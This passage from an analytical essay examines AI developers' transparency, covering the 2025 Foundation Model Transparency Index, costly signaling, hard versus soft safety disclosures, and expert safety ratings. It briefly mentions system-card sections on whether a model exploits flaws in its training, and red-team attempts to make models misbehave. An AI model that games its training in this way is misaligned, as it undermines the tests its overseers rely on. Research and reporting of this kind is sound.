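Open release explains less than the 15-point gap suggests. Among open developers, IBM and AI21 Labs average 81, while the three most prominent, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, average 30. Open developers do score higher on basic facts about the model, such as its size and architecture. Anyone who downloads the weights can work these out, so keeping them secret would gain the developer nothing. All five open developers earned at least three of the four points for model information, while six of the eight closed developers earned none. The weights reveal much less about the training data, and Meta,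 Alibaba and DeepSeek disclose almost as little about it as their closed competitors do.

The EU code of practice is a set of rules, drafted by independent experts, that a developer can follow to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Seven of the 13 companies signed all of it and xAI signed part. The signatories scored higher, but the code is unlikely to be the cause because it appeared midway through the scoring. No company based outside the United States and Europe signed, so the difference in scores may partly reflect where companies are based. A signature is also weak evidence of openness, because the law applies to developers that sell in Europe whether or not they sign, and because Mistral, the only EU company in the index, signed in full but scored 18.

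### Five large companies in the middle

The index scored 13 companies, including five of the six that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers. These five (Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta) took fourth to seventh place and ninth. Five companies picked at random would all fall within six neighboring places only about 3% of the time, so the clustering probably has a cause.

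Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a particularly low rank but have little reason to seek a high one. If so, they should earn the easiest points, and to some extent they do. Forum members score considerably worse than other companies on disclosing what goes into a model and slightly better on disclosing what happens after release. Many of the post-release points are for policies on use, privacy and model behavior, which a company with a large legal department writes anyway.

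Meta's score, however, fell by 29 points in a year, leaving the company in ninth place, which is hard to reconcile with much concern about rank. Microsoft, the sixth member, declined to take part. Its choice does suggest concern about rank, since staying out is the surest way to avoid a low one, but it also means that the cluster leaves Microsoft out.

No direct evidence supports the second half of the claim, that a high rank brings large companies no benefit. Testing it would take sales or survey data on whether customers respond to the scores. Amazon's position suggests customers may not respond much, since its own are the kind that supposedly reward disclosure. Perhaps they buy the model along with Amazon's other cloud services and already trust the supplier.

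Similar costs could produce similar scores even if no company cared about its rank. All five are large or well-funded developers with many competitors and much to lose in court. Anthropic and OpenAI have the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, and Amazon and Google have the same result on 82. Anthropic earned 33 of the 35 points that OpenAI earned.

Forum membership itself seems to matter little. Meta's scores match those of each of the other four on fewer than 70 indicators, but match those of the non-members Alibaba and xAI on 75. Alibaba's and DeepSeek's scores match on 88. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates its members' disclosures.

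*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), the previous edition, found that the Forum's four founders also trailed members of the AI Alliance by a median of 12 points. The Alliance is a coalition that favors open release, and it included IBM and Meta at the time. Meta joined the Forum as that edition came out.

### Why the average rose and then fell

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. The index's method of gathering information, the companies it covered and finally its questions all changed over those years, so the scores don't necessarily show that companies became more open and then less so.

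| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| IBM | Not scored | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | Not scored | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Writer | Not scored | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| These nine companies | Not available | 55 | 49 | −6 |
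| All companies in that year's index | 37 | 58 | 41 | −17 |

The 2023 and 2024 editions used the same 100 indicators. In 2023 the team relied on public information it could find, while in 2024 it asked companies to write reports, which could include facts they had never published. Bommasani and colleagues report that companies released new information on 16.6 indicators on average, which added 14.2 points to the average score. About two-thirds of the 21-point rise in the average score therefore came from information that companies released in response to the index.

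Much of this was hard information. Six companies disclosed for the first time how much computation their model had used, and the company Writer reported that training emitted 207 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent. Companies earned other points more easily. Their share of the available points on data labor, which covers the people who write and label training data, rose from 17% to 50%, largely because more companies reported using no outside workers. Among the 11 companies that did not report this, the share was 36%.

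The 2024 rise also gives legitimacy theory some support. Of the six companies the index has scored every year, the two at the bottom in 2023, Amazon and AI21 Labs, gained 29 and 50 points, while the two at the top, Meta and OpenAI, gained 6 and 1. A poor public ranking threatens a company's standing, and the companies most threatened responded most. But they also had the most easy points left to gain, and figures for computation and carbon are not the soft statements that legitimacy theory predicts. Public exposure seems to have prompted the kind of disclosure that signaling theory would predict.

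Most of the 17-point fall in 2025 came from a change in which companies the index scored. The nine companies in both editions fell by 6 points on average. The five that left had averaged 63 in 2024, and the four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 22 in 2025. Meta and Mistral account for all of the 6-point fall, since the other seven rose by between one and two points on average. Stanford HAI's headline, "Transparency in AI is on the Decline," is true of most of the nine companies, but the drop in the overall average from 58 to 40 overstates how much they changed.

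The indicators changed too. Of the 100, 9 stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team made the other 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging old ones. Many points had also become harder to earn, so a company could lose points without withdrawing any information.

But stricter questions don't easily explain why some companies' scores rose while others fell. IBM and Meta were four points apart in 2024 and 64 points apart in 2025, when both answered the same new questions. The new indicators may have suited IBM better, but they would have had to favor it heavily to produce a gap that large.

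There were also real withdrawals, in which a company stopped disclosing something it had disclosed the year before:

- AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 (1.2 trillion tokens) but not in 2025. It also stopped giving figures for computation, energy and carbon.
- OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 and named nobody in 2025. Its earlier account of how it enforced its usage policies covered human reviewers, automated detection, warnings and bans, while the document for o3 has far less on the subject.
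- Meta had listed the kinds of behavior it restricted in Llama 2, such as help with crime and unqualified medical advice. It published no such list for Llama 4 and no technical report at all. It also stopped disclosing the instructions it gave to people who create training data.

Meta is the clearest case of a company becoming less open. In both years it wrote its own report and released its model openly, so neither lower participation nor a change of release strategy can explain its lower score. It lost 8 points on what went into the model, 13 on the model itself and 8 on what happens after release. Part of OpenAI's 14-point fall also reflects reduced disclosure, but Wan and colleagues only give examples of what it stopped disclosing and do not say how many of the lost points this explains.

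Mistral's 37-point fall is harder to interpret because its 2024 score was for an openly released model and its 2025 score was for a closed one, and because Mistral stopped writing its own report. It lost all 15 points it had earned for disclosing what goes into a model. Some of that loss reflects a decision to keep more secret, and some may only reflect that Mistral did not take part in the process.

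AI21 Labs replaced a checkable figure with a reassuring reference to its suppliers' carbon offset programs, which is a small example of what legitimacy theory predicts. In most of the other withdrawals, companies removed a fact and put nothing in its place, which fits better with a rise in proprietary cost or a loss of interest in being open.

### Taking part as a choice

The share of contacted developers that wrote reports fell from 74% in 2024 (14 of 19) to 30% in 2025 (7 of 23), according to the results page of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The seven developers that wrote reports in 2025 had all taken part before. Anthropic and Mistral wrote reports in 2024 but not in 2025.

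Wan and colleagues name seven companies that declined to take part (01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia) and two that never replied (Stability AI and Zhipu AI). One company thought such transparency was unsuitable for companies that sell to businesses, another said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and a third said its team was too busy. None of these reasons concerns proprietary cost. That would not have stopped a company from taking part, since it could have withheld any answer.

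If customers treated a missing report as bad news, not taking part would hurt a company. Many companies still didn't take part, which suggests that few customers see it that way. The team partly corrected for this by scoring six companies without their help, so that their failure to report shows up as a low score, but the ten companies with no score are missing from the comparison.

Companies that wrote their own reports scored 54 on average, compared with 25 for those that did not. Part of the difference comes from the reports, which can contain facts that nobody outside the company could find. Companies that write reports may also be more open to begin with.

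To separate the two, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on something public, such as released weights or a change log, which the team would have found without a company's help. Companies with their own reports earned 4.6 of the six points and the others earned 3.5. The companies without reports therefore scored about a quarter lower on these indicators, compared with more than half lower overall. Six indicators are too few to settle the matter, but the results suggest that much of the overall gap comes from the missing reports.

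The effect is strongest for indicators about what goes into a model. For 59% of these, only companies that wrote their own reports earned the point, compared with about 20% of other indicators. A low score here can therefore mean that a company refused to disclose something or that nobody asked it in a way it chose to answer.

Anthropic declined to write its own report, but its staff corresponded extensively with Wan and colleagues about the provisional scores. It scored higher than Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, which all wrote their own reports. The team could not tell whether Anthropic spent more or less effort on transparency than in 2024.

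The response stage raised scores by 9.71 points on average, which suggests how much a company's effort can affect its score. The 11-point lead of companies that signed the EU code is barely larger than what a company might gain by responding, but the 39-point lead of business-facing companies is too large to explain that way. Such effort is a poor signal in Spence's sense, because a careless company with enough staff can fill in a questionnaire as easily as a careful one.

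### Where proprietary cost explains silence, and where it fails

When companies explained why they withheld information, they mostly cited proprietary costs. Anthropic referred to competitive advantage and intellectual property. Google argued that details of its training data could help an attacker corrupt that data, and that figures on computation could help competitors reconstruct its approach. It also objected that the industry has no standard method for reporting environmental impact.

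Copyright law gives developers a reason to keep quiet about training data. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over books. Companies in the 2025 index earned only 15% of the available points for describing the properties of their training data and 31% for describing how they acquired it.

An earlier change also suggests that legal risk matters. In 2024, scores rose in every area except external access to training data, where companies' share of the available points fell from 20% to 7%. Bommasani and colleagues attribute this to the risk of liability if the data turned out to contain copyrighted, private or illegal material. A general wish to stand out or to look responsible should have raised disclosure there too, so proprietary cost is the better explanation. The evidence is thin, however, because the area has only two indicators. The fall was from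 four points among ten companies to two among 14.

Competition is probably a large part of why developers disclose so little about computing power. They disclose the least about it for the models that outside estimates suggest used the most. The cost model of disclosure predicts this pattern if the most advanced developers have the most valuable secrets.

Liability may explain why 12 of the 13 companies published results from tests of ability but only four published results from tests of risk. Good ability results attract customers, while published evidence of a risk could help someone who later sues over the resulting harm. But two of the four were Anthropic and OpenAI, which are also exposed to lawsuits. For them, some benefit of publishing risk results must outweigh the liability, and either legitimacy or signaling theory could explain that benefit.

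IBM is the main difficulty for this explanation. It received full marks for disclosing what goes into its model, and it is the only company to name the sources of its licensed data, although the press has widely reported such deals elsewhere in the industry. Another company, Writer, earned every point for disclosing information about computing. Wan and colleagues conclude from such differences that a company's openness depends mostly on what it chooses to prioritize.

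IBM's openness about computing shows that secrecy isn't necessary for the whole industry, but it does not show that Google would lose nothing by publishing the same facts. Disclosure is unlikely to harm every company equally. Competitors working on far larger systems would learn little from the details of IBM's $10 million model.

This defense works less well for training data. Authors and publishers could sue IBM like any other large company, so if it is willing to name its sources, one plausible reason is that it chose them carefully. Disclosure would then carry little risk for a company with clean data and a large risk for one with pirated data, which would meet Spence's condition for a signal. Legal risk is therefore not purely a proprietary cost, because it depends partly on the company's own conduct. A careful developer may still be sued, so silence about data does not prove wrongdoing,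 but it is stronger evidence of wrongdoing than silence about computing.

Proprietary cost also doesn't explain some smaller gaps. Competitors already knew of OpenAI's close ties to Microsoft, so OpenAI protected little when it stopped naming a supplier of computing power. Anthropic and Google cite security when they withhold other facts, yet both describe how they protect their models from theft. Writer and Mistral are both startups that were scored on closed models, but Writer earned 72 points and Mistral 18. Some of that gap arose because Mistral didn't write a report, and the rest looks more like a choice than a difference in proprietary costs.

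### What disclosure laws do to a voluntary score

Both theories are about voluntary disclosure. Once a law requires a disclosure, publishing it shows only that the company obeys the law, though the content may still be informative. In the cost model, fining companies for silence has the same effect as lowering the cost of disclosure, and a large enough fine makes every company disclose.

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and Wan and colleagues gave August 2, 2026, as the date when penalties would begin. Models already on the market when the duties began, including those in the 2025 index, have until August 2027 to comply. Most of the information the Act requires goes to regulators or business customers, not the public. The main exception is a summary of the model's training data, which every covered developer must publish whether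 or not it signed the code of practice.

The index team aligned its 2025 indicators with the EU's template for these summaries, and expects the law to raise scores in later editions. If it does, the public would have more information about training data, where companies have been most secretive, but the higher scores would not show that developers had become more willing to disclose. Bommasani, who leads the index, also helped write the code, so he has an interest in how well the European rules work.

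The code may influence what companies publish as well as how much. It lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, and Google added that risk to its latest safety framework. A reader unaware of the code might take the addition as a sign of Google's own priorities.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, including the thresholds they use to judge catastrophic risk, and a report with each new frontier model. New York's RAISE Act, which places similar duties on large developers, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

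Seven of the 13 companies had disclosed risk thresholds by 2025, before either state law applied. Such disclosure was voluntary then, but California's law now requires it of the developers it covers. The law requires a framework but leaves much of the wording to the company, so a good deal of what a developer discloses to comply can be soft disclosure. It will be more useful to compare covered developers on the specific facts they disclose beyond the legal minimum.

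Companies that California's law doesn't cover still disclose voluntarily. Writer and AI21 Labs are probably too small for its main duties to apply, and IBM's low-cost model falls far short of its computing threshold. If one of these companies and a large frontier developer both earn a point for risk thresholds in a later edition, the point will count the same, although only the company not covered by the law could have chosen not to disclose.

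## Checkable facts or statements of intent: what the most safety-focused firms publish

Totals on the 2025 index combine hard and soft disclosures, so they can't show which kind a company prefers. This matters most for developers that present themselves as especially careful, because both theories predict that these developers will disclose a lot and differ mainly on whether the disclosures will be hard or soft.

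### Which developers count as safety-focused

A company's stated mission is the easiest criterion to apply in identifying safety-focused firms, and also the easiest for a firm to meet. Anthropic describes safety as central to its purpose, and OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity. But IBM also advertises models with "security, safety and governance at their core," as Wan and colleagues point out. IBM is addressing corporate buyers' concerns, while Anthropic and OpenAI also write about disasters such as a biological weapons attack.

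Safety research is harder to fake than a statement of intent, because a company has to hire people who can do it. But outsiders can count only the research that a company publishes, and publishing is a form of disclosure. Researchers who identify safety-focused companies by their papers would therefore learn very little from finding that these companies disclose a lot about safety.

Expert ratings can be circular in the same way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria. A framework is itself a disclosure, so a company could improve its grade by writing a fuller document without working any more safely.

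Choosing companies by their mission statements avoids most of this circularity, because almost any company can write one whether or not it also publishes evidence. If "safety" includes catastrophic risks, Anthropic is the clearest case and OpenAI comes next. Google DeepMind also tests for such risks, but its parent company has many other aims. Any pattern among two or three companies may reflect their own histories, so it is weak evidence about safety-focused companies in general.

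### Costly signals and the delayed release of Claude

In *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner examine how governments and companies could make their intentions about AI credible. They define a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender would suffer political, reputational or monetary harm if it backed down or failed to deliver. A promise that is easy to make can therefore be a costly signal if breaking it would harm the sender. In Spence's account, by contrast, a diploma works as a signal because weaker workers find it harder to get one.

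CSET lists four mechanisms. The last column of the table applies each of them to AI developers.

| Mechanism | How the cost arises | Example from CSET | What a developer could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | The sender commits itself in public and would lose standing by retreating | Public commitments to test AI models | Name a test result at which it will not release a model |
| Sunk costs | The sender accepts the cost from the start | Large investments in testing facilities | Publish audited spending on safety tests |
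| Installment costs | The sender keeps paying in the future | Sustained verification of AI systems | Give outside inspectors permanent access |
| Reducible costs | The sender pays at once but can recover some of the cost later | Investment in more interpretable models | Fund safety research that also improves its products |

A case study in a report by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner compares two attempts by AI companies to show their commitment to safety. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic delayed the release of its chatbot Claude. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner considered the delay the more convincing signal. They also criticized the hype around ChatGPT and the "race to the bottom" in safety that it may have set off, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*.

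The comparison caused trouble because Toner sat on OpenAI's board. Futurism, citing a New York Times report, described a meeting at which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed the paper with her. Fortune (2024) reported Toner's later claim that Altman lied to other board members to try to push her off the board. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. If Toner's account is right, Altman thought an unfavorable comparison could do real damage, though the quarrel is not evidence about which company was safer.

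A better reason to doubt the comparison is that most of the evidence of what the delay cost comes from Anthropic. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said in February 2026 that the company had an early version of Claude before ChatGPT came out in 2022 and held it back for fear of starting an arms race. He called the decision "very commercially expensive," according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). Outsiders can't check how close the model was to being ready or what it would have earned. A company could give the same explanation for a delay if its product had needed another six months of work.

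*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls this problem fakeability, or how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it is supposed to indicate. Outsiders can see a delay but can't know the company's reason for it.

A similar dispute arose in 2026 over Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. On April 7, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for the model, which it did not plan to release to the public because it was so good at hacking. Anthropic instead gave selected partners access so that defenders could prepare, as the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, dismissed the episode as publicity, because Anthropic later added some safeguards and sold the model to anyone who would pay. He saw a precedent in OpenAI's 2019 warning that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release.

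A later release weakens the signal sent by the earlier caution, though it doesn't prove that the caution was insincere, since better safeguards are a good reason to change course. If publicity and later sales make up for some of the revenue lost during a delay, a less careful competitor might also be willing to delay. The test results in the system card are better evidence than the decision to hold the model back, because the partners who used the model could contradict those results.

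A signal also becomes less informative as more companies send it. System cards were still new when OpenAI published one for GPT-4. Now many developers publish them, and California requires large developers to report on each new frontier model, so readers learn little from the existence of a card and have to judge its contents.

### A rubric for AI disclosures

Four tests help separate hard disclosures from soft ones. One is whether another firm could imitate the disclosure, which comes from the idea of fakeability. Another is what a firm would lose by failing, which comes from CSET's definition of a costly signal.

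| Test | A hard disclosure | A soft disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Gives a quantity, an event or a precise condition | Gives a value, an aim or a general approach |
| Checking | An outsider could compare it with a record or repeat the test | Only the company could confirm it |
| Imitation | A careless developer would have to do the work or lie | Any developer could copy the wording |
| Cost of failure | The company would lose customers, money or a legal case | The company could revise it at little cost |

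Many AI disclosures pass some of these tests and fail others, so "partly hard" is often the best description.

In its system cards of early 2025, OpenAI concluded that its models did not meaningfully help novices create biological threats. This is more specific than a statement of concern because it names a kind of user and a kind of harm. But OpenAI did not say how much help would be meaningful, so an outsider who ran an experiment with novices could not tell whether the result contradicted the claim. A careless developer could also publish the same sentence without testing anything. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, the post that announced the review site AISafetyClaims.org, objects that OpenAI did not justify the conclusion. The claim is partly checkable at best, and OpenAI could have made it more checkable by stating in advance which result would have changed its conclusion.

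IBM's risk scores in the transparency index are easier to check because they come from a named test, ATTAQ, that another team could repeat with IBM's code and prompts. However, the scores are for Granite 3.0, while the index assessed Granite 3.3, which may behave differently. Readers can spot this mismatch only because IBM specified which version it tested.

Safety frameworks mostly concern future conduct, which is harder to check. In 2025 Anthropic's framework required stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to obtain or produce biological or similar weapons. The commitment specifies a threshold and a response, but it leaves Anthropic to decide how large an increase is substantial. The company could therefore fail in good faith to recognize that a model had crossed the threshold, or could change the threshold without outsiders noticing.

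When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May, it said it had not determined whether the model needed the stronger safeguards and was applying them as a precaution. Outsiders could check this decision more easily than the commitment behind it, because they could try to get past the safeguards. But they still could not tell where the threshold for requiring those safeguards lay.

Google earned a point in the index for a less definite account of how it releases models. It described a layered approach, used "as appropriate," which "may start with testing internally" before moving on to trusted testers and a small share of users. Google could release its next model to everyone at once without contradicting this statement. The only firm commitment is to do additional testing before a product reaches people under 18, and Google did not specify the tests.

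### Risks, safeguards and inputs in the 2025 scores

The index groups related indicators, so readers can compare what companies disclose about different subjects. The table shows the percentage of available points each company earned.

| Subject (number of indicators) | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | IBM | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks (5) | 60 | 60 | 20 | 100 | 32 |
| Safeguards built into the model (5) | 80 | 80 | 40 | 80 | 37 |
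| Acceptable use policy (5) | 100 | 60 | 80 | 80 | 69 |
| Policy on model behavior (4) | 100 | 75 | 75 | 100 | 67 |
| Usage data (5) | 60 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 25 |
| How the company acquires data (12) | 25 | 8 | 33 | 100 | 31 |
| Properties of the data (5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 15 |
| Computing (9) | 0 | 0 | 11 | 100 | 26 |

Anthropic and OpenAI score well above average on risks and safeguards but below average on inputs. IBM scores at least as high on risks and safeguards and also earns every point for inputs, so a company can be open about both.

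Anthropic earned nearly all the disclosure points that OpenAI did, plus 13 that OpenAI missed. None of the 13 concerns risks or built-in safeguards, where the two companies earned the same points. Three are for usage data, two each are for data acquisition, access to the model and the acceptable use policy, and the other four are each for a different subject. Anthropic was therefore more open than OpenAI overall, but the index doesn't show that it was more open about the dangers of its model.

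Some of the extra points are for hard information. Anthropic published an analysis of a million consumer conversations, and Wan and colleagues consider the company a leader in disclosing how people use its models. It also earned every point for its acceptable use policy, including one that requires statistics on how often the company enforces the policy.

Both companies listed the risks they had considered, published risk test results when they released the model, and disclosed which outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks. The index's counts imply that neither earned the point for disclosing who outside the company had evaluated the model before release; only IBM and Writer did. Neither earned the point for reproducible risk tests either.

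Anthropic, OpenAI and IBM each listed their safeguards, matched them to particular risks, described how they protect their models from theft and published evidence of whether the safeguards work. They were the only ones of the 13 companies to publish that evidence, though none of them gave outsiders the means to repeat the tests.

Anthropic and OpenAI earned seven of the ten points for risks and safeguards. Under the rubric, three of the seven are for information that is at least partly hard: the risk results, the hired evaluators and the evidence that safeguards work. The other four are mostly for lists and descriptions. This is still more hard information about risk than most developers publish, since only four of the 13 released risk test results with their models. Google has a safety framework, but its only point on risks was for listing them.

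IBM leads on risk tests, but its tests cover harms such as explicit content, discrimination and leaks of personal data, and a team can publish the prompts for these without much danger. Publishing prompts that test whether a model will help with biological weapons could spread the knowledge that the developer wants to contain. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore have a reason to withhold some prompts that doesn't apply to IBM. That reason is weaker for tests of less dangerous abilities, and a company could still let a trusted outside group repeat the dangerous tests in private.

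Anthropic earned three of the 34 points for disclosing what goes into a model, all for how it acquires data, and OpenAI earned one. Some of the missing facts bear on safety. An outsider who doesn't know how much computation went into a model is less able to judge how its abilities might compare with those of earlier models, and so how much testing it needs.

### Why a number needs its method

Companies can publish exact figures that are still hard to interpret. In the model card for Llama 4, Meta used a "location-based" method to estimate that training had produced greenhouse gas emissions equivalent to 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide. A "market-based" method, which accounts for Meta's purchases of renewable energy, gave a total of zero. A company that published only the zero would leave readers with a very different impression of the same training.

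Safety tests have the same problem, and there is no common method to settle it. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of completing each of 40 hacking tasks on any attempt. If testers allow one attempt per task, it will complete about 12. If they allow five attempts and count any success, the chance per task rises to 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%, and the model will complete about 33. The gain would usually be smaller in practice, because a model that fails a hard task once will often fail it again. But a developer that reported "12 of 40" without the number of attempts would leave out information readers need to interpret the result.

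The number of attempts is part of elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out what a model can do. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulators should require developers to state and defend their assumptions about elicitation, about who might cause harm and how (the threat model), and about whether the test is a good stand-in for the real danger. A test on novices working alone, for example, reveals little about the threat from a trained team, and a model could answer multiple-choice questions about viruses without being able to guide someone through laboratory work.

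Barnett and Thiergart think developers can't yet justify many of these assumptions well. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which takes a pessimistic view of AI risk. If they are right, even a complete account of the method would leave doubt about whether a model is safe, though readers could at least see which assumptions they were being asked to accept.

An accurate number can also fail to support the conclusion a company draws from it. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* advises policymakers to ask what the company claims, what it tested and whether the two match. Its example is GPQA, a respected set of science questions that companies often use to support inflated claims about reasoning. A model's GPQA score is a fairly checkable fact about how it answers those questions, but "graduate-level reasoning" is a much broader claim and much harder to check.

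### What content analyses have found

Several recent studies of model documentation mainly measure whether developers cover a subject at all. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) recorded which categories of information appeared in 100 model cards. Technical categories appeared in more than 90% of them, while the categories most important for safety often appeared in fewer than half.

The study also compared recent documents from five leading developers. OpenAI's GPT-5 document had the most extensive sections on safety tests, including attempts by several outside organizations to make the model misbehave. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 document had the most detailed reporting on the system as a whole, with sections on how the model acts when working on its own and whether it exploits flaws in its training. The index also places both companies near the top on risks. But recording that a section exists doesn't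 show whether it contains mostly results or mostly assurances.

Counting keywords can mislead in the same way. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) measured how often safety terms appeared in the cards of openly released models. Their frequency depended more on the developer than on the model's popularity or technical features. Cards from Meta and Google used the terms more often, and cards for Alibaba's Qwen models used them less. But on the transparency index, Meta earned only one of the five points for risks and none for built-in safeguards. The two measures cover different models, so they need not conflict, but a company could use safety terms often without publishing much evidence.

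The same study found that safety sections often relied on general warnings, for example that a model "may generate harmful content." Developers did not specify how they had tested the model, what failures they had seen or under what conditions its safeguards failed. A general warning is a soft disclosure even though it admits a fault, because any developer could truthfully give it.

*Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) checked the public documents for 14 widely used image and video generators, recording whether each had a card and whether it reported tests concerning children, explicit content or child sexual abuse material. Among the systems with cards, only OpenAI's Sora models had dedicated sections on child safety. Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma had no public card at all. The researchers caution that missing documentation does not mean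 missing safeguards, but a buyer would have had almost no published information with which to compare these products.

Fewer reviewers have asked whether the published results support the company's conclusions. One person began building AISafetyClaims.org in 2025 to address that question, after reading the latest model cards from OpenAI and Google DeepMind and, for Anthropic, the Claude 3.7 card rather than the newer Claude 4 card. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* reports, as its main finding, that the three companies usually did not explain why their results meant the models were safe, although the models' results often looked strong, especially on biological and cyber threats. It also argues that the companies failed to draw out their models' full abilities and shared too little for outsiders to judge how large the shortfall was.

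This finding bears directly on the two most safety-focused companies because they disclose the most in this area. If it is right, their cards contain fairly hard results followed by soft conclusions. However, one reader made the judgments, without a published set of codes or a second reader to check them, and described the examples in the launch post as "cherry-picked." That reader also doubted that the companies' test results had much effect on their decisions.

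In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi applied a similar standard to documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, ranging from the GPT-4 system card to Meta's report on its Muse Spark model. He asked whether a reader could follow the steps from a measured behavior to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. He argues that a card with a missing step may still be candid and detailed, but readers have to trust the company's judgment. This is also one person's reading, though the standard is clear enough for others to apply.

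*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes a change later in 2025, when Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI began to say that their most powerful models might give extremists substantial help with biological weapons. Their case for safety now depended on blocking dangerous requests and preventing theft of the models. An admission of dangerous ability is harder to dismiss as public relations than a denial, but it means that the case for safety must rest on tests of safeguards, which developers publish even less often than risk tests.

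Safety frameworks raise a different problem, because a company can rewrite its own commitments. *Silent Revision* (2026) sets out to measure changes that leading developers made to their frameworks without disclosing them. Such changes matter for CSET's idea of tying hands, because a promise is a weak signal if a company can drop it unnoticed and without consequences.

No published study appears to have tested signaling theory against legitimacy theory on AI developers' safety documents. *Discourse vs emissions* (2025) offers a template for such a study. It uses language models to analyze companies' climate reporting and draws its hypotheses from both theories. It also suggests that a single company may behave as both theories predict, publishing hard evidence where its performance is strong and symbolic statements where it is weak.

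*The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026) comes closer in subject but does not cover developers' safety documents. It separates operational disclosure about AI from narrative in corporate texts, which is similar to separating hard from soft disclosure. An open-weight language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, classified the passages because there were too many to code by hand. The same approach would work on system cards, but people would need to check a sample. The choice of model would also matter, since such a study would cover Alibaba, which makes Qwen.

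### Hard on risks, silent on inputs, soft on the future?

The evidence supports only parts of the view that safety-focused developers publish checkable facts about their models' risks, say little about inputs, and make hard-to-check statements about what they will do next.

The claim about risks is too generous. Anthropic and OpenAI publish more test results than most developers, but they don't supply enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and critics have found their conclusions poorly supported. IBM and AI21 Labs, which don't have a safety mission, also published risk results. Anthropic and OpenAI seem more distinctive in the seriousness of the dangers they test for. A bad result on biological weapons could bring regulation or a lawsuit, so publishing it is a costlier signal than publishing a score for explicit content.

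The most safety-focused firms disclosed little about inputs, but Midjourney, Mistral and xAI also disclosed little or nothing. Whether a firm has a strong safety mission does not predict how open it is about inputs, as one would expect if proprietary costs explain most of the silence.

The summary also leaves out what happens after release, where Anthropic differs most from OpenAI. Anthropic publishes usage data and a full account of its acceptable use policy, some of which outsiders could compare with their own experience of the product. This information is less sensitive than training data and more specific than a mission statement. It supports signaling theory a little, although it is more about how customers behave than how carefully Anthropic builds its models.

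The claim that statements about the future are soft holds up best. Developers' commitments usually specify a trigger and a response, but the company decides whether the trigger has occurred and can amend the document. Critics say Anthropic has never made clear what evidence would lead it to stop building more powerful models. A developer could answer such criticism by naming a test result that would make it stop, an outside body to judge that result, and a penalty for going ahead anyway.

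There is a more charitable explanation for this vagueness. Brundage's *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* treats credible signaling as an unsolved problem that needs research and pilot projects. On this view, even a careful developer can't yet prove its good intentions, because nobody has built reliable ways to verify them. That would excuse much of the vagueness about how a company will handle abilities that don't exist yet, but it is a weaker excuse for leaving out the number of attempts in a test the company has already run.

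## Expert ratings of safety practice: how they are made and whom they rank highest

Sorting a company's statements into hard and soft shows how far outsiders could check them, but not how well the company manages risk. Three raters have tried to judge risk management more directly. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scores companies' safety frameworks. Zach Stein-Perlman, who also built AISafetyClaims.org, scored companies on his website AI Lab Watch until September 2025. All three rank Anthropic first, but they share some evidence and rely mostly on what the companies themselves publish.

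### How the AI Safety Index produces a grade

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026, and lists no later edition. The index covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Existential safety covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

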